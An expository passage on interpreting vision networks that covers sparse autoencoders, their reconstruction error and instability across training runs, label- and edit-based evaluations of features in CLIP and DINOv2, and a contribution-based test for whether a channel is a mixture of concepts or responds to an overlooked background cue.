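A sparse autoencoder makes no attempt to preserve the channels. It takes the list of a layer's activations, $x$, and computes a longer list of feature values, $z$, from which it tries to restore $x$:

$$z=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\mathsf T}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}^{\mathsf T}z+b$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most feature values to zero. Training adjusts the weights and the constants $b$ so that $\hat x$ stays close to $x$ and few features are active.

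In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's early layers. The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues described have gaps between their angles. Using artificial curves of many orientations and sizes, Gorton found autoencoder features that closely matched the known detectors and others that filled several gaps. The network therefore seems to represent some curves in combinations of channels that a study of single channels would miss. Because the known curve detectors were already among the best-understood channels, this result provides little evidence about how well the method separates mixtures such as cats and cars.

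*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of features spread over several layers. Neither splitting a channel nor training an autoencoder on one layer would fully recover such a feature. The paper notes that understanding the whole network will require more work, including automatic descriptions of the features.

Reconstruction error is the best-known weakness of sparse autoencoders. In the DINOv2 comparison, replacing the real activations with the standard autoencoder's reconstructions lowered accuracy by 6.7 points. The missing part of the signal might contain the feature one is looking for. The JumpReLU version reconstructed almost all of the signal, but its features were less coherent and less predictable than the original units.

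The features can also change from one training run to the next. The DUNE researchers trained each autoencoder three times on the same data from different random starting points, then paired the most similar features and scored how closely their directions matched, with 100 meaning identical. The standard version scored 13, a version called Matryoshka 51, and the archetypal version, which aims for stability, 87. DUNE scored 92, but it has no random starting point, so its runs varied only in the grouping step.

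Costa and Tolooshams note that theoretical work has found that the true features may not be identifiable from the activations. If one run produces a grass feature and another doesn't, neither run alone is good evidence of whether the classifier has one.

Features may also remain mixed or divide in unhelpful ways. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists three common problems. A concept may split across several features, so grass becomes separate features for lawns and meadows. A specialised feature may absorb part of a general one, so the grass feature stops responding on football pitches. Concepts that occur together may also merge, as they could in the toy models of superposition.

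### Checking features against labels and edited images

Klotz and colleagues tested how well features in CLIP and DINOv2 correspond to concepts that people had labelled. They used detailed labels for photographs of birds and object labels for everyday scenes. Because a concept may be split across features, they let up to three features represent it together and counted the concept as detected if any of them was active.

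They caution that a feature can match a label because of a background cue. A feature that follows the sea, for instance, could match "surfboard" well. They therefore used an image generator to edit photographs so that only one thing changed, such as the pattern on a bird's breast, or removed an object and left the rest of the scene in place. For each photograph, let $\delta$ be 1 if the matched features switch on after the edit, −1 if they switch off and 0 if nothing changes. Averaging over all photographs gives

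$$\text{score}=\Delta_{\text{added}}-\Delta_{\text{removed}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{added}}$ is the average for concepts that the edit added and $\Delta_{\text{removed}}$ the average for those it removed. If the surfboard disappears and the sea feature stays on, the feature gains nothing.

The two tests sometimes gave different results. With one type of autoencoder on the bird photographs, features matched the labels better as the number of features rose to 2,048, but their response to edits peaked early and then declined sharply. A larger set contains more features that happen to correlate with a label. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderately sized sets. In every case, the features matched the labels much less well than classifiers trained directly on those labels.

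They also found that a widely used monosemanticity score, based on how similar a feature's images are, barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones or from random activations. DUNE's coherence measure, which is related to this score but uses only the top 100 images, did distinguish DUNE's parts from random divisions.

Removing the object and keeping the scene is close to the experiment needed for the grass map. But Klotz and colleagues report averages over many concepts and do not identify which features followed the background. To find an object's features in an image generator, Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, ranks features only by their activity inside the object's outline, so scenery shared between images does not affect the ranking. Ranking features by their activity outside the outline instead could help find features for scenery.

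### Mixture or overlooked background?

The reasoning behind Hesse and colleagues' definition of polysemantic channels suggests a test for a channel with puzzling top images: compare which earlier channels contribute to its activation on each image. If they differ between images, the channel may be mixed. If they are the same throughout, the images may share a cue that the viewer overlooked.

Some evidence supports this method. The channel for vegetation on the horizon had similar contributions across varied scenes. Dreyer and colleagues also describe a ResNet-50 channel whose top images show toy windmills and dogs. CLIP separates the two, but Dreyer and colleagues think the channel responds to triangular shapes, including the dogs' ears. They report that contributions for abstract features like this can be similar even when the images are very different according to CLIP. However, they identified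 the triangles by looking at the images and did not test the channel with plain triangles. By contrast, InceptionV1's car signal reaches its dog channels through a separate car channel, which is strong evidence of a mixture.

But a channel can detect the same feature through different inputs. Suppose a dog-head detector receives left-facing heads through one earlier channel, right-facing heads through another, and fur through a third. The three channels' contributions might be (4, 0, 1) for one view and (0, 4, 1) for the other. Their cosine similarity is 0.06, far below the threshold of 0.5 that Hesse and colleagues use, although most people would say the detector has one meaning. A grass channel could have the same problem if close-up blades and distant lawns reached it through different inputs.

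Groups can also reflect the composition of the dataset. In one ResNet-50 channel, photographs of lacewings had such similar contributions that they distorted the grouping, and photographs of buckeyes did the same in another. Cows in similar pastures might likewise form their own group within a grass channel. The number of parts DUNE found also doubled when it examined more activations, so finding several groups is weak evidence of a mixture unless the groups also differ in meaning.

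Similar contributions can also mislead, because an earlier channel may respond to both cats and cars and pass the mixture on through a single weight. The test would then wrongly suggest a common cue. All of the contribution-based methods here trace contributions back only one layer. Tracing further might expose the mixture, but tracing too far hides the distinction again, because cats and cars both activate the same edge detectors in the first layer. The result therefore depends on how far back one traces, and no theory specifies the right distance.

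Even when the test correctly detects a shared cause, it does not identify the cue. Distinguishing a response to grass from one to green or fine texture would still require the altered lawns described earlier.

No study appears to have used this test to decide whether a puzzling feature map is mixed or tracks the background. The channels for dark backgrounds and for vegetation on the horizon appear as examples in studies with other aims. Hesse and colleagues chose their settings partly because similar contributions tended to go with classes that are close in WordNet, a database of word meanings. Grass is a background shared by classes that are far apart in WordNet, such as cows and lawnmowers, so it is unclear whether the same threshold would work for a channel that tracks grass.

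One could measure the test's reliability on channels already known to be mixed or to track the background. Adding together two channels with unrelated meanings would create a known mixture. Changing objects and scenery separately, as described earlier, could confirm that other channels track the background. The test's error rate on each kind would show how much to trust its result for a map like the one from 2013.
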